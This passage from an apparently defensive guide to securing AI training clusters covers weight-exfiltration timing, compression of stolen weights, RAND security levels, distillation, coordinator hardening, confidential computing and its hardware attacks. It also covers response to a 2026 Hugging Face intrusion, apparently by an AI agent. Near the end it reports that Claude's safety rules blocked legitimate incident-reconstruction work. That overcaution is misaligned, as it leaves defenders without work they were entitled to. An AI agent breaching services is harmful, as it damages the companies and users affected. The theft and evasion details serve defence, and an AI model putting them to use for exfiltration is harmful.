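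A model's size is its number of parameters (individual weights) multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Network speeds are in bits, and a byte is eight bits, so the minimum transfer time is

$$T = \frac{8\,P\,b}{r}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $b$ is the bytes per parameter and $r$ is the egress rate in bits per second.

Developers commonly store each weight in 2 bytes. At that size, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB, or 1,120 gigabits, and copying it at 1 Gbit/s takes about 19 minutes. A model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 TB, and copying it at the same speed takes about 4.4 hours.

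A checkpoint that can resume training is much larger than the weights alone. In a common setup with AdamW, the job saves each 2-byte weight, a more precise 4-byte copy of it and two 4-byte running averages, for a total of 14 bytes per parameter. For the trillion-parameter model, the checkpoint is 14 TB and would take about 31 hours to transfer. A thief can shrink the model by rounding each weight to one of 16 values, which takes 4 bits, or half a byte, to store. That copy is 0.5 TB and would take just over an hour to transfer. RAND notes that 4-bit versions of models still perform decently.

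A defender can also choose a minimum time for the theft and calculate the highest egress rate that allows. If stealing 2 TB of weights (16 trillion bits) is to take at least 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), the cluster's total unapproved egress must stay below about 6.2 megabits per second (Mbit/s), which is slower than many home internet connections.

| Copy | Size | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Time at 6.2 Mbit/s |
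|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 2 bytes each | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 2 days |
| One trillion parameters, 4 bits each | 0.5 TB | 1.1 hours | 7.5 days |
| One trillion parameters, 2 bytes each | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 30 days |
| One trillion parameters, resumable checkpoint | 14 TB | 31 hours | 7 months |

These times assume that the thief uses all the available bandwidth. A cautious thief might send data more slowly to avoid attention. The limit only delays the theft, so a 30-day delay is useless to an operator who takes 60 days to notice an intruder.

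### Compression

A thief may be able to compress a model much further than its owner would. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out that companies compress models in ways that keep them fast to run. A thief can accept a copy that works poorly and repair it with extra training after the theft.

They tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model with 1.5 billion weights. They shrank it to a sixteenth of its size, then repaired it using about 0.01% as much text as its developers had trained it on. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by only 1.6%. If the same ratio worked for the trillion-parameter model, the stolen copy would be 125 GB, and the 30-day theft would take less than two days.

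The evidence for large models is weaker. Brown and colleagues also shrank a 7-billion-parameter model to about a tenth of its size. The repaired copy scored 48.5% on the same exam, where guessing scores 25%, although they gave it much less repair training. They suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, but they base this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not on a test of the repaired model's performance.

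Compression matters because a shorter theft gives the owner less time to detect it. Brown and colleagues use a simple model in which the owner has the same chance $p$ of detecting the thief each day, so a theft lasting $T$ days succeeds with probability $(1-p)^T$. If $p$ is 1%, a theft that takes 180 days succeeds 16% of the time. Sixteenfold compression shortens the theft to about 11 days and raises the chance of success to 89%. Compressing a very large model takes a lot of computing power, which might attract attention. An attacker who controls the scheduler could run the compression on the victim's GPUs.

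RAND warns that a thief might gain dangerous capabilities from only a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model's weights. It advises defenders to assume that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of its actual size. For the 2 TB model, this lowers the 30-day limit from 6.2 to about 0.6 Mbit/s.

### Several exits and legitimate traffic

Limiting the main internet connection may not be enough. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that weights can also leave through the separate network that operators use to manage machines, or through covert channels. If a cluster had ten exits, each limited to 6.2 Mbit/s, a thief using all of them could take 2 TB in three days. The limit therefore has to apply to the combined traffic from all exits.

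Some thefts never use the cluster's own connection. If the coordinator has a powerful cloud credential, a thief may be able to make the storage service copy a checkpoint directly to another account. The data then stays within the cloud provider's network, so a limit at the edge of the cluster has no effect. An insider with physical access could also carry out 2 TB on a pocket-sized drive.

Theft is harder to spot when a company also makes large legitimate transfers, such as copying checkpoints to a second data centre as a backup or sending a finished model to the machines that serve customers. At 10 Gbit/s, a theft disguised as one of these transfers could copy 2 TB in 27 minutes. The operator needs a reliable way to approve large transfers and check where they go, and the coordinator should not be able to give that approval, because an attacker who controls it could then approve the theft.

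Data centres that serve users also have to send out the model's answers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) acknowledges that strict limits can harm these users, but notes that text is easier to compress than weights. Even without compression, text needs little bandwidth. In one of Brown and colleagues' scenarios, the average user receives 5,000 words a day. At six bytes a word, a million such users would need 2.8 Mbit/s on average, less than half the 30-day limit. Images and video would need much more.

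*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests having the most capable model send only very short answers to a weaker model, which would write the full text for the user. A cluster used only for training doesn't need to send text to users, so its operator can usually set a tighter limit on outgoing data.

### RAND's security levels

Discussions of weight security usually start with RAND's 2024 study. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and reviewed published evidence. They identified 38 ways to get at weights, including unpatched software, stolen passwords, compromised suppliers, bribery and armed break-ins, and found evidence of real attacks for most of them. The experts helped rate how feasible each was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states.

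RAND used those ratings to define five security levels. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks it should usually stop | Example of protection for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Encryption, restricted access and access logs |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central stores, with no direct reading of the weights |
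| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on all outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for copies in production use |

The levels are expert judgements about what should work, and nobody has tested them against real attackers. The experts largely agreed on the first two levels but differed widely on the top two. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

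RAND's suggested output limits are much stricter than a limit that would make theft take 30 days. At SL4, total output per year must not exceed a small share of the model's size, for example 5%. For a 2 TB model, that is 100 GB a year, or about 25 kilobits per second, roughly 240 times slower than the 30-day limit. Even if a thief compressed the weights sixteenfold, stealing them would take 15 months. At SL3, one option lets approved researchers run their own code on the weights if total output per year stays below, for example, 1% of the model's size.

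RAND suggests a monthly quota of 1 GB per researcher, with at most 50 accounts. An attacker who controlled all 50 could take 600 GB a year, enough for a 4-bit copy of a trillion-parameter model in ten months. This total is also far above the 1% limit. An operator should therefore set a limit for the whole system first, then divide it among users.

Some experts called limits on outbound data extremely useful and possible without much inconvenience, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work. Who is right probably depends on the cluster. A stable training run may need to send out little besides its checkpoints and measurements, while researchers who debug models or move them between sites need to send much more.

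RAND's SL3 rule against reading the weights directly is especially hard to follow on an ordinary training cluster, where the scheduler can run any program under the account that saves checkpoints.

### What Anthropic and others have done since

In May 2025, Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its model Claude Opus 4. They include two-person approval for access to the weights and "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit outgoing data and help detect unusual transfers. Anthropic expects eventually to make the limits low enough that even an attacker who had significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. This is the right goal for a cluster whose coordinator might be compromised, provided the coordinator can't change the limits.

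The announcement gives no figure for the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. Anthropic designed the controls mainly to stop sophisticated attackers who don't work for states, so there is little evidence about how well they would protect its models from a determined intelligence agency.

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about data centres that only run finished models. It proposes buildings with strictly separated systems and one-way data links, and concludes that companies could build them now with proven technology. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, restricted physical access and software that rarely changes. Training would be much harder to do in such a building, because researchers constantly change their code and the cluster has to keep writing new weights.

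Other groups are trying to make SL5 practical. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national programme to improve the security of hardware, software, staff and buildings. In a May 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart described an industry-wide task force of about 40 people that aims to give US laboratories the option of using SL5 within three years. These are plans, so an assessor shouldn't assume that any existing training cluster meets SL5.

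### What a thief gains and still needs

A thief with a complete copy of the weights can run the model without the owner's safeguards or monitoring. The owner can't block requests, close the thief's account or recall the copy. The thief can also retrain the model, for example to remove its safety training. An early checkpoint may not have had any safety training yet, since developers usually add most of it late in training.

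Running a stolen model is far cheaper than training one. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, but less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens. At that price, a billion tokens would cost under $5,000. These figures date from 2024 and cover only computing costs, but the gap is so large that someone who could never afford to train such a model might still want to steal it.

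The thief still needs suitable computers to run the model. A 2 TB model needs at least 25 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each just to hold its weights. A 4-bit copy fits on eight, which is a single server. Many companies and criminal groups could get that hardware, especially by renting it or using a cluster hijacked from someone else. Serving millions of users would take far more GPUs.

A thief also needs software that can run the model. Free programs support many common designs, but a thief might have to write new code for an unusual one. Checkpoints often record the name and dimensions of each table of weights, and RAND notes that a thief might be able to infer the design from the structure of the weights. The thief would also need the table that converts text into tokens, a small file that developers often keep near the checkpoint.

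Someone who steals only a model's weights doesn't learn how to build the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), compares weights with the techniques and know-how behind them. Stolen weights are useful immediately. Stolen know-how can improve several generations of models, but only someone with enough computing power, data and skilled engineers can make full use of it. A criminal group might therefore prefer the weights, while a rival laboratory might gain more from the know-how.

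An attacker who controls a coordinator may be able to take both the training code, which shows how the developers built the model, and the training settings, which record choices that may have taken many expensive experiments to find. Limits on outgoing data barely protect either, since 100 MB of code takes about two minutes to copy at 6.2 Mbit/s. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some valuable ideas are so short that an employee could reveal them in conversation.

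Intermediate checkpoints are most useful to a rival with a large cluster. A rival that steals one when the run is 90% complete, along with the code and data, can finish the run with about a tenth of the computation. A series of checkpoints also shows how the model changed during training. Most thieves have little use for the optimizer state, because they can retrain a model without it. A defender should therefore plan for the theft of a 0.5 TB or 2 TB copy rather than rely on the 31 hours needed to steal the full 14 TB.

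### Evidence that weights have been stolen

There is little public evidence that anyone has stolen weights from a training cluster. RAND counts one leak, arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time. Meta's LLaMA spread online in 2023 after Meta had shared it with selected researchers. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a version of one of the company's models. Neither case required a break-in at a training cluster, because the owners had already given copies to outsiders.

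The first breach at Fireworks AI comes closer. Customers reportedly lost incomplete models, but the published accounts don't establish whether the attackers took usable weights. In ShadowRay 2.0, the attackers could reach weight files, but Oligo's researchers had no evidence that anyone copied them.

The shortage of known cases doesn't show that thefts of model weights are rare. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public, but they were talking about cyberattacks in general, so this isn't evidence of secret model thefts. An owner may also never learn that its weights were stolen. Brown and colleagues recommend hidden watermarks in the weights, which could help an owner recognize a stolen copy, but only if the owner can examine it.

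### Distillation

Some reports of AI "theft" describe distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Companies often use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models, but it becomes contentious when a rival collects the answers secretly or against the owner's terms. The rival doesn't get the weights, and needs only accounts with access to the model, not control of a training cluster.

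In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its models. According to Just Security, Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges that the companies had with Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts could have looked like those of ordinary users.

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the US government made similar accusations in April. TechRadar notes that the Chinese Embassy in Washington denied them and said that Beijing takes protecting intellectual property seriously. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that a joint warning from three US security agencies in September named six companies based in China and covered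 Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Even if true, these accusations don't show that anyone copied the weights of those models.

The results of distillation are also less certain. A stolen copy behaves exactly like the original, while a distilled model only imitates it. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models typically perform significantly worse than the models they learned from. They also describe research that recovered a model's exact final layer through its public interface, but this layer is only a small part of the weights.

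An attacker who has captured a coordinator could combine the two approaches by running the model on the victim's own GPUs and sending out only its answers. A million answers of 4 kilobytes each would total 4 GB, which would take less than an hour and a half to send at 6.2 Mbit/s. A limit that delays the theft of the weights for a month would therefore do almost nothing to stop this.

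## Limiting what a captured coordinator can reach

Egress limits slow the theft of weights, but an attacker on the coordinator can still read data, copy credentials and run the model. To prevent that, the operator has to remove permissions. Removing other systems' and users' permissions to control the coordinator makes a takeover less likely, while removing the coordinator's own permissions makes a takeover less damaging. The easiest measures mostly do the former, so a team that stops early may have a well-guarded coordinator that can still control the rest of the system.

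### Closing the job interface

A team should start by blocking access to the head node from the internet and from office machines that don't need it, so that strangers can't submit jobs. After CISA's 2026 warning, Anyscale pointed out that every machine inside the network boundary can in effect submit work to Ray, and advised drawing the boundary as tightly as the workload allows. For most teams, that means admitting only the workers and one guarded entry point for developers. Alibaba Cloud, which offers Ray on its Kubernetes service, warns that an intruder in Ray can also threaten the Kubernetes cluster underneath and the customer's cloud resources.

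The team should then require a token. Ray sends the token over an unencrypted web connection, so anyone listening on the network could copy it. An encrypted tunnel or proxy prevents that. From version 2.61, a head node without a token won't start and a machine with the wrong token can't join, so a mistake in setting up the token stops a job instead of exposing the cluster.

These measures take little work. Every machine and developer needs a copy of the token, and changing it means stopping the cluster, which is best done between training runs. But the head node can still reach everything it could before, and an attacker who controls a worker can usually read the token there.

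### Putting management on a separate network

*High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) is guidance for supercomputers from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Most of it also applies to training clusters because the two kinds of system are similar enough. It divides a system into four zones. Users log in through the access zone, jobs run in the computing zone, and files are in the storage zone. The management zone contains the scheduler and the services that configure and monitor everything else. Ordinary users can send requests to the scheduler but can't log in to its machine. Administrators reach it through a bastion host (a single guarded entry machine) or an encrypted connection with its own login.

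NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), a draft that Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) later finalized, recommends that administrators' routes into the management zone not overlap with users' routes. This removes the routes from login machines to the management services. A thief with a researcher's password could still submit jobs as that researcher, but would have no direct route to the scheduler's operating system.

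The separate network also protects the baseboard management controllers, small processors inside servers that let administrators restart a machine or change its basic software remotely, even when its operating system isn't running. The NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) warns that an attacker who gets into one of these controllers may be able to install malicious firmware that survives replacing the operating system and even the disk.

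NIST's design puts the scheduler in the same zone as the tools that manage these controllers, which is a weakness. A scheduler doesn't need to rewrite firmware, so the operator should block its access to the controllers, and also to the servers that decide which software each machine runs. Guo and colleagues note that many sites already give fewer people access to those servers than to the rest of the management zone.

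This separation requires extra network equipment or configuration and gives administrators a slower route. The scheduler must still be able to start jobs on the workers, so the most important connection remains. A shared credential can also undo the separation. Guo and colleagues warn that, depending on the configuration, root access on one worker may be equivalent to root access on the whole system.

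NIST recommends that people provide a second login factor when they switch to another identity inside the system. This would hinder an intruder moving between accounts by hand, but a scheduler starts jobs for many users without asking them each time, so an attacker who controls it can start jobs as those users without a second factor.

### Separate identities for jobs and clusters

When users share a token, the cluster can't distinguish between them. Since Ray 2.55, operators have been able to use Kubernetes to control who may use each Ray cluster, so an administrator can withdraw one person's access without affecting anyone else. The withdrawal can take up to five minutes to take effect because Ray caches approved tokens. The user could start a program in that time, so the administrator should also check for jobs submitted just after the withdrawal.

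Each job should also run under its own account, which can open only the dataset it trains on and its own checkpoint folder. Microsoft similarly recommends that AI gateways have a dedicated account, access to only the necessary parts of the database, and separate keys for each team. It also advises keeping keys in a managed secret store instead of in a program's settings, where the attackers it studied had looked for them.

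Running each job under its own account removes its access to other jobs' data. Somebody has to create the accounts, and some jobs will fail at first because their permissions are too narrow. The benefit is much smaller when the attacker has captured the coordinator, because a scheduler that can start jobs under any of 50 accounts gives the attacker access to all 50.

The remedy is several coordinators, each with authority over fewer jobs. Suppose a company has ten projects, and each coordinator has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year. If the projects share one cluster with one coordinator, there is a 2% chance that all ten are exposed. If each project has its own cluster and coordinator, the chance that an attacker captures at least one coordinator is $1-0.98^{10}$, or about 18%, but each takeover exposes only one project. The expected number of exposed projects is 0.2 either way.

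Splitting the cluster into ten, one per project, replaces the risk of a rare disaster with smaller, more frequent losses. This is better for a company that could survive losing one project but not all ten, and it allows stricter protection for the most valuable project. However, teams can't lend each other idle GPUs as easily. If all ten clusters run on one Kubernetes installation, its control plane still controls all of them.

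### Rejecting over-privileged jobs

Kubernetes can check each new job against a set of rules before accepting it. The rules should reject jobs that request root privileges, access to the host machine's disk, control over other containers or the use of another project's account. This blocks the path from a job to the machine it runs on, and from there to the control plane. A rule of this kind could have stopped the Hugging Face intruder before it got root on its first machine.

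A list of permitted settings is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because the cluster then rejects any setting its operator didn't think of. Lists of forbidden settings are easy to get wrong, as SAP found when Wiz's researchers got past its checks. Guo and colleagues suggest limiting each container to the file systems, network connections and operating system functions it needs.

Strict rules are hard to keep for training jobs because many need direct access to GPUs and fast network hardware. Guo and colleagues point out that machines exchanging data directly between their memories can bypass the operating system's kernel and its protections. An operator who approves such access should therefore keep mutually untrusted jobs on separate networks.

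A job may also find data that an earlier job left in a GPU's memory. Guo and colleagues recommend resetting GPUs and restarting machines between jobs, but acknowledge that this has to be balanced against keeping the hardware busy. A ten-minute restart takes up 14% of a machine's time when jobs last an hour but only 0.1% when they last a week, so large training runs lose little time to it.

Admission rules protect the coordinator from jobs, but they don't protect jobs once an attacker has captured the control plane, because the control plane enforces the rules and the attacker can turn them off.

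### Storage that checks the job's identity

Even with the measures above, a captured coordinator can access most of the cluster's files. On many supercomputers, the storage system relies on the machines connected to it to enforce file permissions. Guo and colleagues warn that a rogue machine that can connect to such a file system has complete control over all its data.

In a safer design, the storage system checks a credential that the coordinator cannot issue. The person submitting a job logs in with a second factor to an identity service outside the cluster. The service issues a credential that covers one dataset and one checkpoint folder and expires when the job should be finished. The worker presents that credential whenever it opens a file, and the storage system rejects any request outside those limits.

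When each worker holds a credential that opens only its own job's data, the coordinator cannot read the stored files directly. It can still run code on the workers, so an attacker who controls it can take a job's credential while the job is running. If a store holds 200 datasets and three running jobs each use a different one, a takeover would expose those three instead of all 200, plus any used by jobs that start before the operator removes the attacker.

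Long training runs complicate this design. A six-week run needs either a credential valid for six weeks or something that automatically renews a shorter one. If the coordinator handles the renewals, it can again obtain credentials for the stored files.

Encrypting each user's files with a separate key has a similar limit. Guo and colleagues write that even an administrator cannot read such files without the key, which is true while the files are in storage. During training, however, the key and the decrypted data must be in the worker's memory, where an attacker with root can read them. Separate keys therefore protect datasets and finished models that nobody is using.

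Guo and Tomlinson recommend "zero trust", which means checking every request from every user, machine and program, wherever it comes from. They write that this prevents an attacker from stealing the model even after compromising one component. That claim is too optimistic if the component is the scheduler, because the checks should allow its requests to start jobs on workers.

The extra checks take time, and someone has to manage the keys. Guo and colleagues still strongly recommend separate access for each user where possible, and advise operators to measure how much a security tool slows the system before adopting it. With little extra effort, operators can also let jobs create new checkpoints but not change or delete old ones, so that a captured coordinator can't tamper with models already saved.

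### Replicas and shared approval

Operators often run several copies of a coordinator, called replicas, so that the cluster keeps working when one fails. Replicas make secrets easier to steal, because each one usually holds everything a thief needs. With three copies of etcd, for example, an attacker can take the cluster's stored data from any one of them. (Encrypting the secrets before they reach etcd helps if the key is elsewhere.)

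Suppose each of three coordinators has a 2% chance of compromise, independently of the others. The chance that an attacker compromises at least one is

$$1-(1-0.02)^3 = 1-0.941192 \approx 5.9\%$$

so adding two replicas nearly triples the risk. Now suppose that two of the three must approve an action. The attacker needs to compromise exactly two, which can happen in three ways, or all three:

$$3 \times 0.02^2 \times 0.98 + 0.02^3 = 0.001184 \approx 0.12\%$$

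This is about a fiftieth of the risk with three ordinary replicas, and a seventeenth of the risk with a single coordinator.

The calculation assumes that the compromises are independent, which is rarely true of three machines running the same software. Suppose each coordinator has a 2% chance of compromise, but half of that comes from a shared flaw that would let an attacker compromise all three at once. The chance that at least two are compromised is then about 1.03%, almost nine times the earlier figure. The approvers should therefore use different software and have different administrators, or be people with separate physical security keys.

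Voting in etcd is designed to keep its copies consistent when a machine crashes, and it doesn't provide this protection. Most members must agree before etcd records a change, but if an attacker controls one member and submits a false change as an ordinary request, the others will record it. Reading the secrets on that member's disk requires no vote.

Shared approval is too slow for starting ordinary jobs, but it suits rare actions with serious consequences, like exporting a checkpoint or making someone an administrator. Guo and Tomlinson recommend human approval for critical actions, such as putting a model into production. Requiring two of three approvers need not cause long delays. If each is independently unreachable 10% of the time, fewer than two are available 2.8% of the time.

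The approval works against a captured coordinator only if the storage or identity service enforces it, because the coordinator could skip its own check. That service must also show approvers the actual request, including where the data will go. If they see only the coordinator's description, an attacker could present a theft as a routine backup.

### Confidential computing

None of these measures stops a coordinator that can run code on a worker from reading what the worker is processing. Confidential computing is an attempt to remove that arrow. It uses special hardware to run a program in an area that even the machine's administrator shouldn't be able to read. For a training job, it works as follows:

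1. The processor encrypts the protected program's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so another program that reads the memory gets only scrambled data.
2. As the program loads, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of its code.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. This signed evidence of what is running is called attestation.
4. A key service outside the cluster checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs. If it matches, the service sends the program the keys for its data and model.
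5. The program decrypts the data inside the protected area and encrypts each checkpoint before saving it.

A coordinator could then schedule work it could not read. It would choose the machines, start and stop the job, and see how long it ran and how much data it moved. If an attacker on the coordinator replaced the training program with one that copied the weights, the program's fingerprint would change and the key service would withhold the keys.

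This works only if the fingerprint covers everything that controls the program. Ray is difficult because approving an ordinary Ray worker would in effect approve any program sent to it. The operator would have to approve one fixed job or make the worker accept only code that a developer has signed. PyTorch's connections between workers would also need authentication, because an attacker could otherwise send instructions to an approved program after it started.

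Researchers who change their code many times a day would find this tiresome. It is more practical during a long run whose code rarely changes, which is also when the model is most valuable. The map should include a new arrow from anyone who can add programs to the approved list, and adding a program should require two people.

### Training on protected GPUs

Early versions of confidential computing had far too little protected memory for modern models. *Plinius* (Yuhala, Felber and colleagues, 2021) trained image-recognition models inside Intel SGX enclaves, protected areas of an ordinary processor's memory. An enclave at the time had 93.5 MB of usable memory, enough for about 23 million weights at four bytes each, with no room left for code or data. Larger programs had to keep moving encrypted pieces in and out. The system also kept an encrypted copy of the model in memory that survives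 a power cut, and saving that copy was 3.2 times faster than saving a checkpoint to disk.

NVIDIA brought the technique to large GPUs with its H100. A single protected GPU can run a model with little slowdown, but protection slows training on several GPUs much more because they must encrypt and decrypt the gradients they constantly exchange. Jonghyun Lee and colleagues at the University of Southern California reported in 2025 that, with four protected GPUs, a data-parallel training step took eight times as long on average, and almost 42 times as long for the worst-affected model.

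Newer hardware does much of this encryption itself. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs encrypt the direct links between them, and the company advertises nearly the same speed as without encryption. In January 2026 it announced a system that extends the protection to a whole rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. But a large training run uses many racks, and the traffic between them needs protection too. NIST said in its 2025 draft that encrypting a supercomputer's internal traffic might be impractical for now. A team should therefore time its own training job on the full number of machines before relying on a vendor's figure.

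### Attacks on protected hardware

Recent attacks show that data centre operators who can open the machines can sometimes get past confidential computing, so Guo and Tomlinson's claim that it keeps data isolated even from operators is too strong. In 2025 a group including researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM, a $50 device that sits between a server's processor and its memory. It defeated Intel's and AMD's protections on servers using DDR4, an older type of memory.

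A few weeks later, another team published TEE.fail, an attack that worked on the newer DDR5 memory with less than $1,000 of equipment. The researchers extracted the keys that sign attestations, which let them forge evidence that a program was running in a protected area. They could also make work appear to be running on a protected NVIDIA GPU when it wasn't.

An attacker who has taken over a coordinator remotely can't attach a device to a memory slot. But an accomplice with one machine elsewhere could use stolen attestation keys to make that machine look like an approved worker, and the key service might then send it the keys to the model. The operator can defend against this by having the key service check that each machine is one of those in its cluster, as well as checking the machine's signature.

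Some attacks need no physical access. In a side-channel attack, a program on the same machine infers secrets from indirect signs, such as how long the processor takes on a task. Yuhala and colleagues left such attacks out of their threat model. In 2018, the Foreshadow attack used software alone to extract an attestation key from Intel SGX, and Intel had to release updates. A key service should therefore also refuse machines without current security updates.

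Confidential computing is still worth using against a remote takeover of the coordinator, because reading the weights would then require a second, much harder attack. It gives weaker protection against a cloud provider or a data centre technician. It also doesn't guarantee that the model is correct. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which attackers changed data in a GPU's memory by disturbing neighbouring memory cells, which badly reduced a model's accuracy.

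### Redesigning a small cluster

Suppose three teams share nine workers under one Ray head node, which runs on Kubernetes. Each team has ten datasets and is training one model. Every worker has a cloud role that gives it access to all of the teams' storage and lets it manage other machines in the account. The program that manages Ray has administrator rights over Kubernetes, as it did on one cluster in the first ShadowRay campaign. All the machines, including the servers' management controllers, are on one network with unrestricted access to the internet.

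The company first blocks internet access to the job interface and requires a token, which takes perhaps a day. It then moves the management controllers to a separate network that neither Ray nor Kubernetes can reach. It gives each team its own Ray cluster with three workers on an isolated network, and removes administrator rights from the program that manages Ray. Kubernetes rejects jobs that request access to the host machine.

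Finally, the company replaces the workers' cloud role with credentials for individual jobs, which an outside identity service issues after the user logs in. Exporting a checkpoint now requires two approvals, and equipment outside the cluster blocks unapproved destinations and limits outgoing traffic. The table covers the case where each team is running one job on one dataset.

| What an attacker can reach | Before: shared head node | After: one team's head node | After: Kubernetes control plane |
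|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | All nine | Three | All nine |
| Datasets | All 30 | One | Three |
| Models in training | All three | One | All three |
| Finished models in storage | All | None | None |
| Other machines in the cloud account | Yes | No | No |
| Servers' management controllers | Yes | No | No |
| Large transfers to the internet | Unrestricted | Blocked or slow | Blocked or slow |

The attacker could reach more datasets and models if the teams started new jobs before the company noticed the takeover. The redesign protects stored data well, but it does much less for models in training. An attacker who captures the Kubernetes control plane can still read all three models, because the workers have to hold the weights to train them.

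If one of those models were especially valuable, the company could move its training job to machines with confidential computing. An attacker who had captured the control plane could still stop the job, but could read the weights only by breaking the hardware's protection or getting a malicious program onto the approved list. The other teams could keep using ordinary workers and avoid the extra cost and approvals.

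The teams lose some flexibility, since a job that needs six workers no longer fits on any one team's cluster. The company also depends on two new services, one that issues identities and one that releases keys. They are easier to defend than a head node because they don't run researchers' programs, but they need to be added to the map. If one cloud administrator account controls both services and the storage, a thief with that account can bypass most of the redesign's protections without compromising a coordinator.

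## Establishing what was taken or altered after a takeover

Even on the redesigned cluster, an attacker who captured one team's head node could reach a dataset and a model in training. After a takeover, the company has to remove the attacker, find out what they read or copied, and check whether they changed anything. The order matters because an attacker who still has access can undo parts of this work.

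### The order of response

1. Preserve the logs held outside the cluster, such as the cloud provider's records and the network traffic records.
2. Cut off the attacker's access by isolating the coordinator and workers from the internet and the rest of the company.
3. Revoke credentials, starting with those that can issue others.
4. Rebuild the coordinator from software the attacker couldn't have changed.
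5. Check or rebuild the workers, then check the stored data and models.

The team should first preserve the logs, because many services delete old ones automatically and an attacker with a cloud credential might delete the rest on noticing the response. This should take minutes, since at 1 Gbit/s an attacker can copy another 450 GB every hour. The team should also copy a machine's memory before switching it off, because the memory may hold the only trace of the attacker's programs.

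If the team replaces credentials before cutting off access, the attacker can read the new ones. The intruder at Hugging Face could read the secrets stored in the company's clusters, so a new database password saved there would have been exposed immediately.

The team should first revoke signing keys, cloud administrator accounts and any other credentials that can create new ones. An attacker who still has a signing key can replace every ordinary token the team revokes, which is why the signing key left behind at OpenAI was dangerous.

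If a team rebuilds the coordinator before revoking credentials, the attacker may log in to the new one with an old key. A compromised worker can also let the attacker back in. According to noze, the Hugging Face intruder had self-restarting programs on eleven machines, so cleaning only ten would have left it a way back. The team should therefore rebuild each worker before that worker rejoins the cluster.

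The team checks stored models last because an attacker who controls a machine can make it report that an altered file is intact. The team can make the storage read-only during the second step, then run the checks from a clean machine.

### Detection and clean-up at Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the July 2026 intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort through security alerts. The company says it found the break-in by correlating several signals. By then, the intruder had been inside for about two and a half days.

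Some of Hugging Face's security tools had picked up signs of the attack earlier. noze reports that the alerts weren't given enough priority, so nobody connected them while the attack was running. The timing made this worse, since about two thirds of the 17,613 actions the company later recovered took place on Saturday 11 July and Sunday 12 July. The security team cut the intruder's network access on Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that this didn't happen reliably before.

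The volume of activity also helped hide the attack. Most of the intruder's actions failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*), and the company explained that "the successful path was hidden inside the noise" of those failures (quoted in Constellation Research, *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*).

Reconstructing that many actions by hand was impractical, so Hugging Face had AI agents build the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of days. The company first tried Anthropic's Claude models, but their safety rules blocked much of the work because it involved real attack code. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the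 logs from going to another company. An operator should choose and test a model it can run itself before an incident.

The reconstruction depended partly on luck, because a more careful attacker would probably have left much less evidence. skybrian-links quotes Hugging Face's statement that it recovered the actions from the agent's own logs on a code sandbox, an isolated environment the intruder had used as a base. Elastic, a security software company, lists encryption keys among the things the intruder left behind. The keys were useful because much of the intruder's traffic was encoded. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and investigators found the rest by reproducing the encoding.

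Hugging Face closed the two flaws that had let the intruder in, rebuilt the compromised machines and revoked the affected credentials. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution and advised its users to replace their access tokens. It also tightened the rules on which containers its clusters accept, and blocked containers from reaching the metadata service that had supplied the cloud role. Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* reports that Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure.

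According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about stolen credentials it had found in its own investigation, and learned that they had already been revoked.

### Grading each loss

For each asset on the map, the assessor can now decide whether the attacker had access to it, read it or copied it out. Each finding requires different records as evidence.

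| Grade | Records that support it | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
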